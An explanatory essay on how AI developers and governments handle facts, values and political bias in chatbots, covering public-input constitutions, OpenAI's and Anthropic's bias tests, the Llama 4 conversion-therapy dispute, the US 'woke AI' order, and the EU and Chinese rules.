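Anthropic trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on its own. The two did about equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and the model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias. The similar test scores are weak evidence that public input doesn't reduce accuracy, because the tests contain few facts that large groups of people reject. Anthropic later adopted one principle from the public's constitution, on respect for people with disabilities, for its Claude 3 models.

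OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Everyone had to be able to read English. Each person reviewed five to 20 prompts, ranked four answers to each, and explained their choices. They also scored ready-made criteria for judging the answers and wrote some of their own.

OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement over pairs of answers, a random ranking would have scored 50%. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model interpreted the rules. Some of the agreement could therefore come from GPT-5 having learned what people like, so the figure may overstate support for the Spec.

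OpenAI based the survey's prompts on principles in the Spec that "could plausibly be considered subjective", so the survey was not meant to cover facts. Yet disagreements between the participants and the model clustered around critiques of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, as well as political and sexual content. A critique of pseudoscience can involve both a factual question, such as whether a treatment works, and a question of value, such as how harshly a chatbot should criticise the people who sell it. Participants ranked whole answers, so the rankings cannot show whether they disagreed with the model about the facts or the values.

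OpenAI's researchers and a model both drafted changes to the Spec based on the results. The company's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. In its notes for September 2025, OpenAI credits the survey with several clarifications and improvements. But participants never saw the final proposals, and the project focused on preferences most of them shared.

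In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence about what people want, while OpenAI kept the authority to decide. The company was open about this, so it avoided the fault he calls misattribution. The limitations it lists include doubts about whether such an automated process makes the resulting rules legitimate enough. A representative panel whose decisions bound the company would better address those doubts, provided it voted only on questions of value.

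### How developers test for political bias

Anthropic published a test of political bias in November 2025. It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair contains matching requests for opposing sides, such as one for an essay praising the Democratic approach to healthcare and one for an essay praising the Republican approach. A grading model then checks whether the two answers are equal in quality and engagement.

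Fortune (2025) reports even-handedness scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. All five models are now old, and Claude did the main grading. When Anthropic used GPT-5 as a second grader, the two graders differed most on Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Claude marked down pairs of answers in which one merely called the issue complex or one side got noticeably stronger arguments and evidence, while GPT-5 sometimes passed them.

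Claude's standard is better for the essays on healthcare, because a vague answer to one side gives that side less help. But on factual disputes, it could give accurate models lower scores. If one user asks for evidence that humans are warming the climate and another asks for evidence that they are not, an accurate model will give the first user much stronger evidence. If five of every 100 pairs concerned disputes like this, a model that answered them accurately might score 95%, while one that invented an equally strong case for both sides could score 100%. Small differences at the top of the table therefore do not show which model is better.

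Anthropic wants Claude to stay factually accurate on political subjects and to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. The even-handedness score doesn't measure whether Claude recognises where consensus exists.

OpenAI's October 2025 test for political bias contains about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grading model scores the answers for five faults, including giving personal political opinions, covering only one side and dismissing the user's viewpoint. OpenAI counts dismissing a viewpoint as bias only when it goes beyond factual disagreement, so the tested model may correct a false premise. The company reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors.

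But a polite answer with a false statistic could still score well, since none of the five faults is inaccuracy. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) present broader tests of whether OpenAI's models follow the Spec. Passing them would show that the models follow the company's rules, but not that the rules separate facts from opinions correctly. To check the rules themselves, a developer could add questions whose answers outside experts have checked, and score the models' responses for accuracy before balance.

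### Conversion therapy and both sides

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it claimed that leading language models had historically leaned left on debated political and social topics. It wanted Llama to be able to explain both sides of a contentious issue, and reported that refusals on such topics had fallen from 7% with the previous model to below 2%. GLAAD, an American LGBTQ advocacy group, objected that the new model's answers included claims in favour of conversion therapy, which tries to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. It accused Meta of treating junk science as equal to established research.

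GLAAD's objection is right about the medical claims. In 2009, an American Psychological Association task force found too little evidence that efforts to change sexual orientation work, and found that some people reported harm. Later research linked the practice to depression and suicide attempts. Researchers cannot randomly assign people to the therapy, so the size of the harm is less certain than the lack of demonstrated benefit.

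Whether the law should stop a religious adult from choosing conversion therapy is a different question from whether the therapy works. People who accept all the evidence can disagree about the law because they weigh personal freedom and protection from harm differently. A chatbot could describe both sides of that debate without suggesting that researchers are evenly divided on whether the therapy works. Gay people who have undergone it, and religious people on both sides of the legal question, could help word that description.

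In one example from OpenAI's October 2025 Spec, a user asks for a paragraph arguing that conversion therapy is outdated and harmful. A good answer cites the findings of medical bodies and makes clear that it does not condemn any religion. Refusing would violate the Spec. The example may well have come from the public survey, given the disagreements there about pseudoscience. OpenAI also allows models to explain that a practice has no factual support, but not to condemn it wholesale or try to persuade the user.

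A second dispute at Meta involved a factual error. Its chatbot had falsely claimed that the conservative activist Robby Starbuck took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He sued, and under a settlement in August 2025 he became an adviser to Meta on political bias in AI. Correcting the claim required only the record of who was there. An adviser with strong political views might notice bias that Meta's staff had missed, but a single adviser from one side is a poor substitute for a varied panel.

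### The American order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two conditions for language models that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars models from distorting answers in favour of dogmas such as diversity, equity and inclusion. It also bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless users ask for them or can easily see them.

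The order's examples mix facts and values. In one, an AI model changed the race or sex of historical figures. Google's Gemini had produced pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms of 1943, which misrepresented history. In another, a model's answer was that nobody should misgender a person even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, a moral judgement few people would share. OpenAI's Spec calls for a plain "Yes" to nearly the same question, whether misgendering someone would be acceptable in that case.

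The White House budget office issued guidance on 11 December 2025 and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. Contracts for language models must include the two principles. Vendors must supply an acceptable-use policy, documents describing the model, instructions for users and a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies can also ask for more, such as bias test results. The guidance therefore mostly covers how vendors work and does not list approved answers.

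Supporters can fairly argue that any buyer may specify what it wants, and that the order doesn't regulate what companies sell to the public. Truthfulness and openness about uncertainty are also good requirements. But an agency has to decide whether an answer was truthful, and if it ends a contract because the vendor broke the terms, the order makes the vendor pay for taking the model out of service.

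The order also lists systemic racism and unconscious bias among the concepts it associates with DEI, although both involve claims that researchers can test. Patrick Kline and colleagues, for example, sent about 84,000 fictitious job applications to large American employers and reported in 2022 that those with distinctively Black names were about two percentage points less likely to receive a reply. A model should be able to report that result without an official treating it as ideology, though whether the result justifies a particular hiring policy is a value judgement.

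The government's view of the facts can also change, as it did when the CDC rewrote its page on vaccines and autism. The order doesn't require models to repeat that page, but a company that wants federal contracts might hedge about vaccines to avoid a dispute, even if no official asks it to.

In July 2025, Andrew Bailey, then attorney general of Missouri, demanded documents from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because some chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He treated the ranking as a straightforward historical question. A president's actions are matters of record, but ranking presidents requires deciding which actions matter most. Because Bailey treated this value judgement as a fact, he could accuse the companies of deceiving consumers.

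It is hard to tell how far political pressure has changed the models. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* connects Anthropic's bias test to the order, but notes that Anthropic does not. The timing of the test's publication is consistent with a connection, but Anthropic reports that it has trained its models on traits related to even-handedness since early 2024, more than a year before the order. The pressure may have encouraged Anthropic to publish the test without being the reason for the training.

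### Rules in Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques that cause significant harm and requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it has no general requirement that chatbots be truthful or politically neutral. A July 2025 code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, names harmful manipulation as one of the serious risks. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large platforms to assess their effects on public debate and elections. Regulators therefore mainly judge how companies manage risk. They do not certify individual answers as true, but they still have some influence over content because someone has to decide what harms public debate.

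China's 2023 rules for public generative AI services require content to uphold "core socialist values" and developers to improve accuracy. These aims conflict when an accurate answer embarrasses the government. A 2024 technical document calls for a bank of at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse, with a minimum refusal rate of 95%. A user who receives such a refusal cannot tell whether the answer is unknown, disputed or forbidden. OpenAI's Spec, by contrast, gives a refusal to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square as an example of a wrong answer.
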